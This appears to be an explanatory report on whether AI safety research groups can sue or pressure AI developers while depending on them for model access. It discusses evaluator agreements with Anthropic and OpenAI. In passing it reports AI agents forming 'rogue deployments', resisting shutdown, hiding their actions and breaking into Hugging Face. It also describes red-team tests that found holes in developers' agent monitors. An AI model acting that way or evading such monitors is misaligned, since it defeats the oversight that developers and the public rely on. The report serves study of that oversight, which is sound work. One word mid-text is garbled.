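# Do Adversarial and Legal Strategies Against AI Developers Fit the Norms of AI Safety Research Organisations?

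## Which organisations face this choice, and what counts as adversarial?

AI safety is a field of research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing severe harm. A few AI developers build most of the systems at issue, the best known being OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Outsiders who want to change how these companies behave have two broad options. Cooperative engagement means influencing a developer with its consent, through joint research, testing, advice or employment. An adversarial strategy means influencing a developer against its wishes, through legal, financial or reputational pressure.

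For most of its history, the field leaned towards cooperation. In late 2025, the news outlet Transformer described a movement that had worked mostly behind the scenes, through jobs at the developers, in government and at think tanks, in *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* Confrontation has since become more common. In November 2026, four nonprofits sued five developers to block further development of their models, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. It is harder to say whether a research organisation could act in a similar way and continue its research.

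Fear of losing control of AI is behind much of this activity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts and published in February of that year, defines loss of control as scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Developers train their models on huge amounts of data and cannot fully predict the resulting behaviour, so a model can end up pursuing a goal they never intended. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. That failure was harmless, but a far more capable system with a wrong goal might give false information, hide what it was doing or resist shutdown. If people had by then connected it to power grids or financial systems, they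 might not get a chance to correct the mistake.

Experts disagree sharply about how likely this is. Some think human extinction is plausible, while others expect AI systems never to acquire the necessary abilities, or monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. The February report concluded, on evidence up to December 2025, that the systems of the day could not cause loss of control. More recent evidence is somewhat less reassuring. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally in February and March 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that these agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make one highly robust. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published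 in August, still treats the evidence as evidence about particular capabilities, not about full loss of control.

### The organisations and what they need from developers

A safety research organisation is separate from the developers and mainly produces research or testing meant to reduce severe risks from AI. Technical research groups, evaluators and many policy institutes fit that description, though they depend on developers to very different degrees.

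In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, a technical research group, had spent three weeks stress-testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and had found new vulnerabilities. Redwood's researchers can do plenty of work on publicly available models without anyone's permission, but this project required OpenAI's agreement.

Evaluators, which test developers' models or review their safety claims, depend on developers most. METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It has taken no funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers, though it uses a significant amount of free model time from the companies. It mainly needs access, meaning whatever a developer lets outsiders see or use. For the spring 2026 assessment, the four participating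 companies shared their most capable internal models, the raw text those models generate while working through a problem, and non-public information about how staff used and monitored AI.

So far evaluators have mostly needed developers' consent to get such things, but that may change a little. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), an Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from January 2028. But developers will still commission the audits themselves, and they might be slow to hire an evaluator that has repeatedly sued developers.

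Policy institutes need developers less. At the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), 70% of the work is private memos and letters, each written for a single policymaker, according to its co-founder Charbel in *The invisible side of AI governance*. CeSIA most needs the trust of officials, and from developers it mainly needs information. It worked on the questions for the Hiroshima AI Process, an international scheme under which developers report how they manage risk, and helped add questions on whistleblower protection and thresholds for severe risk. Policy institutes can also have ties to developers through employment. LawAI, an institute for legal research on AI, says in *Practical legal analysis for AI policy* that alumni of its programmes hold senior roles at leading AI companies, among other places.

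A safety advocacy group tries to change law, public opinion or company conduct, and treats research as secondary or does none. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful models, does not rely on developers for anything they could withdraw. Felix de Simone, an organising director at its US branch, told Transformer that the lesson of climate campaigning was "we shouldn't trust industry".

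Litigation nonprofits, by contrast, need a client with a grievance and the developer's documents. They need little goodwill from the developer to get those documents, because a court can order it to hand them over. Tech Justice Law, for example, recounts in *Ensuring AI Safety* that in 2024 it sued the chatbot company Character.AI, its co-founders and Google on behalf of Megan Garcia, in what it calls the first wrongful death case against an AI chatbot company.

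Funders don't need anything from developers directly, but many of their grantees do. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has supported both cooperative and adversarial organisations. METR lists the fund as a supporter, and Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST)*, an entry in an online database, records $150,000 in 2025 for LASST, a litigation group. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, in *Impact Litigation for Safe AI* (2026), introduced LASST as the first impact-litigation nonprofit dedicated to the safe development of AI. Impact litigation means lawsuits chosen for their effect on law or industry conduct as well as for what they win the plaintiff.

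### The range of tactics

The list below runs from the least confrontational tactic to the most. The order is rough because a bad grade in a widely read scorecard may well harm a developer more than a protest by a dozen people.

1. Private advice. In the spring 2026 assessment METR wrote a private report for each company before it published anything.
2. Published criticism. In March 2026 METR announced that a staff member had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and had discovered several new vulnerabilities. An Anthropic employee had initiated the collaboration, so criticism in public can still be a form of cooperation.
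3. Scorecards and open letters. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, grades developers on safety. According to the EA Crux Project's *Lab Safety Culture*, a wiki page, no company scored above C+ overall in winter 2025, and every one got a D or an F for existential safety. Open letters vary more. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed one in May 2023 that compared AI with other existential threats, as someone who was suing the company pointed out in Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*.
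4. Complaints to regulators. Tyler Whitmer, who runs LASST, co-wrote letters to the attorneys general of California and Delaware about OpenAI's plan to restructure itself.
5. Amicus briefs. An amicus brief is a legal argument submitted to a court by someone who is not a party to the case.
6. Lawful protest. People who join a PauseAI demonstration commit themselves to nonviolence and to respect for bystanders and police, under PauseAI's *Protesters Code of Conduct*. Others have gone further within the law: Michael Trazzi spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. Researchers sometimes turn up too. Platformer, in *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*, found the computer science professor David Krueger at a 2026 protest against OpenAI.
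7. Lawsuits. A plaintiff must have standing, the legal requirement that it has suffered the kind of harm that entitles it to sue. It can ask for money, for an injunction (a court order to do something or to stop doing it), or for both.
8. Civil disobedience. On 22 February 2025 members of Stop AI, a group separate from PauseAI, chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. A jury later returned a verdict against one of the protesters, which the San Francisco District Attorney welcomed.

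Stop AI planned from the start to defend its actions in court. In a 2024 post, *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, the group announced that its members would plead necessity, the defence that someone broke the law in an emergency to prevent a greater harm. If the plea succeeded, the group hoped to keep blocking entrances legally. Fortune (2026) reported that a member of its defence team served Altman with a subpoena on stage at a San Francisco theatre. PauseAI, by contrast, does not allow its members to do anything illegal.

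### Why "legal" and "adversarial" are different properties

Several of these tactics involve courts, but not everything that involves a court is an attack on a developer.

California's Assembly Bill 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI sued the state's attorney general, arguing that the law violates its right to free speech, and asked for a preliminary injunction to suspend enforcement during the case. The district court refused and xAI appealed. LASST, joined by 28 scholars and civil society groups, then filed an amicus brief defending the law. According to a summary by S.T.O.P., a group that works on surveillance, in *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026), they likened the required disclosures to ingredient labels and argued that xAI had already complied without apparent harm to its business.

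xAI can hardly have enjoyed this, since it wants the law gone. But the brief is a defence of a statute. It contains no request that the court punish xAI for how it builds or sells its models, and it makes no demand on any other developer beyond what the law already requires. An evaluator that signed such a brief would be taking a much smaller risk with its working relationships than one that sued.

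A brief can also support neither side. Tech Justice Law, which has sued other AI companies, announced such a brief in Anthropic's litigation with the US Department of War. Some legal work is cooperative. METR conducted its 2026 assessment under written agreements with four developers that gave the companies no right to approve the final publication.

Adversarial tactics that don't involve a court are just as common. A consumer boycott is meant to cost the company money. A hunger strike outside a developer's office is also adversarial, and it is lawful in most places.

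People often confuse this pair of terms with another used in the field, "inside game" and "outside game". An inside game seeks change through relationships with decision-makers, and an outside game seeks it through pressure from the public, the press or the courts. Charbel treats the two as ends of a spectrum and describes a matching difference in manner. Someone with a "bazooka" arrives at a meeting and fires off urgent talking points, while the "useful assistant" finds out what the official is working on, helps with that, and raises the larger worry months later. Charbel also concedes that the distinctions people group under "insider" and "outsider" do not always coincide. When ControlAI, an advocacy group, briefs a member of parliament, the work is insider-ish but fairly visible.

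An inside game with the government can be adversarial towards a developer, as when an adviser quietly persuades a regulator to fine one. We can therefore infer little from CeSIA's discreet style about how it would treat a developer. An organisation could avoid every protest and lawsuit and still work hard to bring in rules that developers oppose.

### What would show that a norm exists

A norm is a shared expectation about how members of a group should act, which people uphold through approval, disapproval, hiring or funding rather than law. If safety research organisations have a norm against confronting developers, there should be evidence of it. The clearest evidence would be a written policy.

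Organisations in this field write policies about their dealings with developers. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, which cover its relationships with developers among other things. METR also publishes a conflict-of-interest policy and a set of principles for working with AI companies. PauseAI has rules on protest. Rules about taking a developer to court, however, seem to be rare, at least in public. Some evidence even points towards accepting litigation, since the Legal Priorities Project, the research body that later became LawAI, listed among its aims supporting litigation that might reduce existential risk. If there is a norm against suing, it is probably unwritten, and we have to infer it from conduct and argument.

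The reasons people give are the next best evidence, especially when the reasons are slightly embarrassing. METR wrote of its 2026 assessment that its work "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies", and that this had affected how hard it pushed back on redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim because the claim was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main conclusions. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, has named three forces that discourage researchers and developers' employees from criticising developers: confidentiality agreements, the developers' informal power to make life harder for critics and their colleagues, and a general wish to be "researchers / neutral experts rather than an advocacy group". Only the last is a norm in the full sense. The other two are closer to ordinary prudence, because they would restrain even a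 researcher who thought confrontation entirely proper. It is reasonable to guess that people who hesitate over an unflattering sentence would hesitate more over a lawsuit, but this evidence is only about criticism.

Funding is harder to interpret. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, compared with LASST's grant of $150,000. Funders may be avoiding litigation, or they may think that testing AI models is more useful and costs more. The grant does show that at least one funder has been willing to pay for legal work.

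Norms persist partly because people criticise those who break ranks. The researcher and writer Anton Leicht has made this kind of criticism, arguing that a popular movement "exposes reasonable AI safety organisations to association with perceived crackpot protesters". De Simone criticised the other side, complaining to Transformer that some people in AI safety still see certain developers as "good guys". If both criticisms are common, the field may have two competing norms, held by different groups.

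Finally, the absence of lawsuits is much evidence of a norm against suing only among organisations that could sue and choose not to. A research organisation may never have sued a developer because its staff think it would be wrong, or because it has no lawyers, no budget for them, or no legal standing, since a catastrophe that has not happened has not yet injured anyone.

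## How did cooperation with AI developers become the default?

Many of the people who worried most about AI in the 2010s were friends, funders or colleagues of the people building it, and some had helped to start the companies. When a serious argument about opposing AI developers began around 2022, doing so would have meant turning against people they knew well.

### Early ties to DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

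Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who made a fortune from Skype, was among the first rich people to take the danger of AI seriously. He was convinced by a four-hour conversation in March 2009 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023), Tallinn then became an early funder and board member of DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014. Through MIRI he met Dario Amodei, who later worked at OpenAI and then co-founded Anthropic. Tallinn put more than $100 million into startups, on the theory that his money would "displace money that doesn't care".

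In those years it was hard to say who counted as an outsider. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) lists OpenAI, DeepMind's ethics unit and several university centres among the groups that the AI community set up to study and shape AI's effects on society. People pressed for safety through efforts that companies could join. A conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 led to an open letter with over 8,000 signatures, another at Asilomar in 2017 produced a set of principles, and more than 90 companies and nonprofits joined the Partnership on AI.

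AI researchers and technology workers could be confrontational when they wanted to be. In April 2018, 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme, and by June Google had announced that it would not renew the contract. Fifty researchers boycotted a Korean university over suspected work on autonomous weapons, and the university soon promised not to do any. Belfield attributes such successes partly to the scarcity of AI talent, which gave employees bargaining power. Safety researchers inside the developers had some of the same power. But the protesters were objecting to an existing contract or partnership, while people worried about a system that did not yet exist had nothing as definite to ask a company to cancel.

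In March 2017, Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, made the largest early gift from a safety-minded funder to a developer. It gave $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Holden Karnofsky, who ran the foundation, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the money.

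Open Philanthropy thought that a few leading AI organisations would strongly influence whether safety research became a respectable and practical career. It also thought that if AI powerful enough to transform society arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any group that worked only on reducing risk. It therefore sought influence through a partnership with OpenAI, and planned to check whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did.

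The announcement also disclosed personal ties. Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. People with such close ties are unlikely to start out as adversaries, though the grant may still have been a good decision. According to Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, the foundation generally stopped publishing these disclosures in August 2017 and took down most of the old ones, partly because some seemed to intrude needlessly on the privacy of staff and grantees.

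At OpenAI, Amodei pushed forward the language models that led to ChatGPT. Then he and several colleagues left to found Anthropic. People familiar with the matter told Semafor that the group left partly because they thought OpenAI paid too little attention to safety. Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, also invested. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX later bought about $500 million of non-voting shares. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was then a prominent supporter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that supplied much of AI safety's money and staff.

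Even then, Tallinn welcomed a company focused on safety but worried about "proliferation", because one more competitor could speed up all the others. By April 2023 he had decided that "Plan A failed". The Future of Life Institute, which he had co-founded, had just published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and neither Anthropic nor the other developers he had backed signed it. (Anthropic's Jack Clark said the company had a policy of not signing petitions.) Tallinn complained that people at the companies were worried in private but avoided acting on their worries in public. He still considered Anthropic the most safety-conscious developer he had seen.

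In April 2026 he looked back again on the podcast Manifold. He said he had not wanted a seat on Anthropic's board because it would have been a conflict of interest and interfered with his work at the Future of Life Institute. He added that each investor had less influence as the board grew, and that he did not think he could make a company do something it did not want to do. This is one investor's experience, and an engineer on a safety team may have more say over a particular model than a shareholder does. Still, it suggests that early money bought less control than people had hoped. It is harder to judge whether the money sped up the race, since Anthropic's founders could probably have raised it elsewhere.

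### Cooperation between companies

Much of the early writing on cooperation in AI was about cooperation between developers, rather than between developers and safety organisations. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI, asked how rival developers could avoid cutting corners on safety. They worried about a race in which one company tests less to save time, its rivals do the same to keep up, and everyone ends in roughly the position they would have held anyway, but with more dangerous products. In their terms, a company "cooperates" if it keeps up an acceptable level of spending on safety and "defects" if it does not. Companies can cooperate in this sense and still compete hard on everything else.

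Suppose a company thinks there is a probability *p* that its rival will cooperate. Let *a* be what the company gains if both cooperate, *b* what it gains if it cooperates alone, *c* what it gains if it alone defects, and *d* what it gains if both defect. It should cooperate when

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

Five factors make this more likely:

1. High trust: the company is more confident that its rival will cooperate (*p* is higher).
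2. Shared upside: it expects more from mutual cooperation (*a* is higher).
3. Low exposure: it loses less if it is careful and its rival is not (*b* is higher).
4. Low advantage: it gains less by exploiting a careful rival (*c* is lower).
5. Shared downside: it expects a worse result if everyone is careless (*d* is lower).

Take, as a made-up example, *a* = 3, *b* = 0, *c* = 4 and *d* = 1. Cooperating is then worth 3*p* and defecting is worth 3*p* + 1, so the company will defect however much it trusts its rival. If any company that skimps on safety can expect to pay damages worth 2, *c* falls to 2 and *d* to −1. Defecting is then worth 3*p* − 1, so the company will cooperate even with a rival it does not trust at all.

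Askell and colleagues count legal liability and government regulation among the things that help companies cooperate with each other. Whether a nonprofit should cooperate with a company is a separate question. A nonprofit that sues a careless developer has not "defected" in their sense, because it isn't one of the companies whose cooperation they analyse. If the threat of a lawsuit makes carelessness expensive, it may even help those companies cooperate.

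The paper does acknowledge limits to liability. A company cannot fully pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns, and courts may be too slow if AI improves very suddenly. The paper also says that companies trust each other more when they are open about their work, and a developer that fears being sued might well publish less. The paper therefore partly supports both sides of the present dispute, but it does not support a general rule against confrontation.

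### Alexander's case for keeping the alliance

Scott Alexander made that argument much more directly in *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, a 2022 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Readers kept asking him why a movement so afraid of AI did so little to fight the companies building it.

Alexander asks readers to imagine that oil companies and environmental groups all belonged to one "fossil fuel community" and went to the same parties, and that Greta Thunberg might one day get bored of protesting and become a coal baron. AI was like that, he writes, with two of the biggest safety teams working inside DeepMind and OpenAI. Many people in AI safety thought that nobody yet knew how to make very powerful AI safe and that the best hope was to delay it, so he asks why they didn't behave like environmentalists.Ближe ties might make sense if safety were like preventing plane crashes, which is a natural job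 for people who build planes. He rules out anything violent or illegal. He has in mind glaring a little at a friend who takes a job making AI more powerful, or campaigning for regulation, even clumsy regulation.

His answer starts with history. People worried about AI safety founded the leading developers, often for safety reasons. DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg wrote a doctoral thesis on superintelligence, and another co-founder, Demis Hassabis, had talked of pausing when it came close. OpenAI's founders publicly presented it as protection against dangerous AI, and Anthropic's founders presented their company as an even more careful alternative. This history explains the closeness but does little to justify it, because people who are worried about a danger and found a company that adds to it are, if anything, more responsible for the harm.

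Alexander's case depends more on the race between developers. He argued that a campaign of shame would hurt the companies most sensitive to shame, which he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If they slowed down, companies that cared less, such as Facebook, would take the lead. He asked whether readers would rather OpenAI built superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook built it in 2044. He admitted that he had invented the dates, and that a delay from 2030 to 2060 might be worthwhile because researchers could learn so much in 30 years.

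Alexander is fairly open to governments slowing down all AI developers at once. He considers a coalition with trade unions and privacy campaigners, limits on training data, safety standards, and rules that large developers would welcome because the rules would crush smaller rivals. The main obstacle is China, which American rules do not bind. When he raised this with people who work on AI policy, they asked whether a deal with China was really harder than making superintelligence safe, and he conceded the point.

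Finally, he asked what the field would lose by turning on its allies. The developers paid for good safety teams and gave them access to the latest models. AI researchers in general were neutral or friendly, but a conflict might lead them to see safety advocates as Texas oilmen see environmentalists, and fewer would then switch to safety work. If relations stayed good, companies might also agree to stopgap measures, such as a common policy on publishing dangerous results. He found the case for betrayal "pretty slim".

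The argument about shame has two weaknesses. It applies to pressure that only a conscientious company would feel, while a law or a court order binds other companies too. It also depends on the leading developers staying more careful than those behind them, and Alexander himself thought Anthropic would probably give up its caution eventually. The argument about lost access is stronger, at least for organisations that need access, because it doesn't depend on which developer is ahead. Evaluators now get much of their access under formal agreements, which a developer can decline to renew.

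### Grace's reply

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, replied in December 2022 with *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She was more interested in why so few people around her would consider slowing AI down than in proving that it should be done. She wrote that people who planned to design a perfectly good superintelligence dismissed persuading others not to build a bad one as too ambitious. She agreed with another writer that there had been a "quasi-taboo" on the subject. She suspected that people disliked being in conflict with others, and that the phrase "slow down AI" made them think of sabotage or terrorism before lobbying. She added that she saw only one part of a large community.

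Grace replies to the race argument with a simple game. Two players each decide whether to build a weapon, and a player who builds loses 1 unit. If only one builds, that player takes 10 units from the other. Grace then changes the game so that building may destroy everything, and each player loses 10 units if it does. The table gives the payoff to one player, "you", in each case.

| | Both build | Only you build | Only your rival builds | Nobody builds |
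|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary arms race | −1 | +9 | −10 | 0 |
| Building always destroys everything | −11 | −11 | −10 | 0 |
| Building destroys everything half the time | −6 | −1 | −10 | 0 |

In the ordinary arms race, you should build regardless of what your rival does. If building always ends in disaster, you should not build, even if your rival does. If the odds of disaster are even, you should do what your rival does. When the rival builds, you get −6 by building and −10 by not building, and when the rival doesn't, you get −1 by building and 0 by not building. In this third game, two players who could talk to each other would have good reason to agree not to build. Grace does not claim that these numbers describe the real world. Her point is that the argument "we are in a race, so we must run" depends on how likely disaster is, and that people had been making it without doing the calculation.

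She also attacked the idea that pushing for slower progress would be "defecting" against friends at the developers. Those friends did not want to destroy the world either, and many of them agreed that the risk was serious, so a call for caution was in a sense on their side. Nobody had a moral right to endanger everyone else, so critics would not be violating one. Developers might well react badly, but in that case, she wrote, people should say "we might get punished" instead of talking about betrayal. Her distinction is much like the one between prudence and a norm. An evaluator that depends on access has a prudential reason to keep quiet, but that is no reason to disapprove of someone else who speaks up.

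Grace was also irritated by how loosely people used the word "we". Even if it were a betrayal for the AI safety community to oppose developers, many people outside the community have a stake in the outcome and have promised the developers nothing. Some groups could therefore keep their access to developers while others applied pressure. This would work only if developers distinguished between them, and they might not bother if the groups shared funders and friends.

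Still, Grace only guessed that some effort to slow AI was a good idea, and said she could go either way. The methods she listed ranged from public criticism to quiet negotiation. Her essay weakens the case for refusing to think about opposition, but does much less to show that any particular kind of opposition would work.

### How the default sustains itself

People can keep cooperating with developers for the sake of their careers and friendships, even when the arguments for cooperation no longer persuade them. In the 2010s and early 2020s, a young researcher who wanted to study the most powerful models had few places to work besides the developers. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with roots in effective altruism, recommended safety jobs at Anthropic. Denouncing such a company therefore meant denouncing a possible future employer and, quite likely, the current employer of several friends.

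Developers also gain from this arrangement. Tallinn argued on Manifold that leaders who acknowledge the danger seem more legitimate to their own staff and find it easier to recruit talented people. He was therefore somewhat unsure of their motives, though fairly sure that many of them believe what they say. Acknowledging the danger brings these benefits whether or not the leaders are sincere, so a good reputation among safety researchers is worth real money to a company.

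Friendship seems to matter at every level. Tallinn was asked whether it was hard to be close to people whose work frightened him. He said that in practice it wasn't, because his worry was intellectual and his friendships were intuitive. His answer shows how someone can believe that a company is doing something terribly dangerous and still feel little urge to treat the people who run it differently.

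The main funder of AI safety research had also funded OpenAI, and the donor behind it had invested in Anthropic. Karnofsky later married Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. Some people in the field have complained that these links made them nervous about campaigning publicly for stricter rules. These complaints are anecdotal and do not show that the funder ever punished a critic. But a grantee who only suspects that criticism would be unwelcome may still keep quiet, and the funder may never find out.

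In 2024 Akash Wasil, who works on AI policy, argued that the field under-rewards criticism of developers. One reason may be that a critic personally loses goodwill and perhaps a job offer, while any benefit is spread across everyone whom a more careful company would protect. A researcher who publishes a good paper with a developer, by contrast, gets the credit for it. Beth Barnes of METR similarly listed pressures on would-be critics, including the wish to look like a neutral expert. Such pressures could discourage criticism without anyone enforcing a rule, if each person noticed which colleagues get invited back.

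### Do the field's manners protect developers?

Some critics within the field think that its norms of discussion have made things worse. On the online forums where much of that discussion takes place, people often expect anyone who writes something damaging about a person or an organisation to support it with sources, as a journalist would. The critics call this a selective demand for rigour, because praise doesn't have to meet the same standard, and they think it leaves readers with too favourable a view of the developers. They point to an old discussion about OpenAI in which one of the most popular answers encouraged people who cared about safety to consider working there. They want the field to be more willing to regard developers as opponents, while remaining polite to them.

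Defenders of the custom reply that high standards improve criticism without softening it. They welcome harsh attacks backed by solid evidence, and they argue that a community that checks its accusations does more damage when it makes one. They also deny that the field was ever simply on the developers' side. Forum opinion of OpenAI was mixed or worse, and a person can advise a friend to join a company's safety team while believing that the company as a whole does harm. Some also defend the whole strategy of engagement, arguing that without it the leading developers would have been companies with hardly any interest in safety, and the world would have gained only a couple of years.

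Careful criticism probably does carry more weight, as the defenders say, but that is a reason to ask for evidence from everyone, including people who praise a developer's safety work. Even an equal standard would be harder for critics to meet, because the best evidence about a developer is usually inside the company, where employees may have signed confidentiality agreements. By 2023 some people in the field were openly debating whether to get around this problem by taking developers to court.

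## What do evaluators gain and give up in return for access?

The best practical reason for staying on good terms with AI developers is that outsiders need their cooperation for some kinds of research. Evaluators can test public models on their own, but only the developer can show them its unreleased models, its training methods, or recent records of what its own AI agents did.

The pace of progress at Anthropic is an example. In autumn 2026, someone who looked only at the company's public models could argue that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz considered this claim valid until METR published results that included models Anthropic had not released. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.) METR had those results because Anthropic had invited it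 in.

### What Anthropic offers

Evaluators used to work under tighter terms. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 under a standard non-disclosure agreement. Sato, a METR staff member, later listed what METR had cut from the public version: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. Sato said that none of this had affected the conclusions.

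In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", just after the public learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story published by CNA, both companies had wanted significant control in negotiations over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaking trade secrets. Anthropic became more flexible as the talks went on.

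Anthropic announced the outcome on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees now have company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to colleagues. The evaluators have no access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture (the design of the network). Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic worries about leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work with its competitors, though Anthropic says it generally tries to share such details when there is a strong reason.

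METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories that it defined beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted content, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). In exchange, binding agreements cover the six, and even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see their work.

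Only METR has these terms. Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators, and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest. It does narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish them. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freer publication after SecureBio finishes reviewing a chapter on chemical and biological weapons. An evaluator in that position has more to lose from a harsh review than METR does, because the company it is reviewing will decide whether to promote it.

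METR takes no payment for any of this. Anthropic made its commitment unilaterally and could presumably withdraw it. Before the October terms came out, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued that Anthropic could revoke at will any authority METR had over it. The terms are an improvement because they protect what METR may publish, but they don't give METR a right to continued access.

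### What OpenAI offers

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four assessors, each with a different job. Depending on the task, they can see models saved partway through training, source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documents, and talk to some of the researchers responsible, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

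| Assessor | What it examines | Some limits on the work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | A team of six for four months, with access to approved staff only |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Narrower than METR's own proposal; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope |
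| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. According to Apollo, as reported in UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to hide data merely because it is unflattering. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names.

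The rule on conversations is the most restrictive. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. A reader might then learn that something is missing without knowing what it is.

Many safety researchers thought this fell well short of the September promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio, in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that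 assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed the voluntary agreements but made the more basic complaint that none of the four assessors would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR had asked to examine internal incidents, citing the Hugging Face breach as an example, but did not get this access in the first phase.

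The work is also short-term. Apollo's pilot lasts four months and Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks, with a follow-on of about eight weeks intended for early 2027. If an assessor embarrassed OpenAI, the company could let the work end and not arrange any more, without removing the assessor early. Outsiders would find it hard to tell this from a change of priorities.

### What METR has said about Anthropic

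If access silenced critics completely, METR's reports on Anthropic would be polite and empty. They are neither.

In May 2026 METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's February risk report, in which Anthropic had argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating AI research. METR judged that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR had seen five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen of its questions. It then published an updated review alongside the original, with an appendix on the differences, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report accordingly. Access seems to have given METR some influence as well as information.

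METR next reviewed a larger claim, Anthropic's August rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". Misalignment means that models pursue goals their developer did not intend. Anthropic had rated the risk "very low" in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report, without the employee-like access that Anthropic had announced five days earlier, and described their review as relatively lightweight.

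Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples in the internal version that Anthropic had withheld from the public also made them think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

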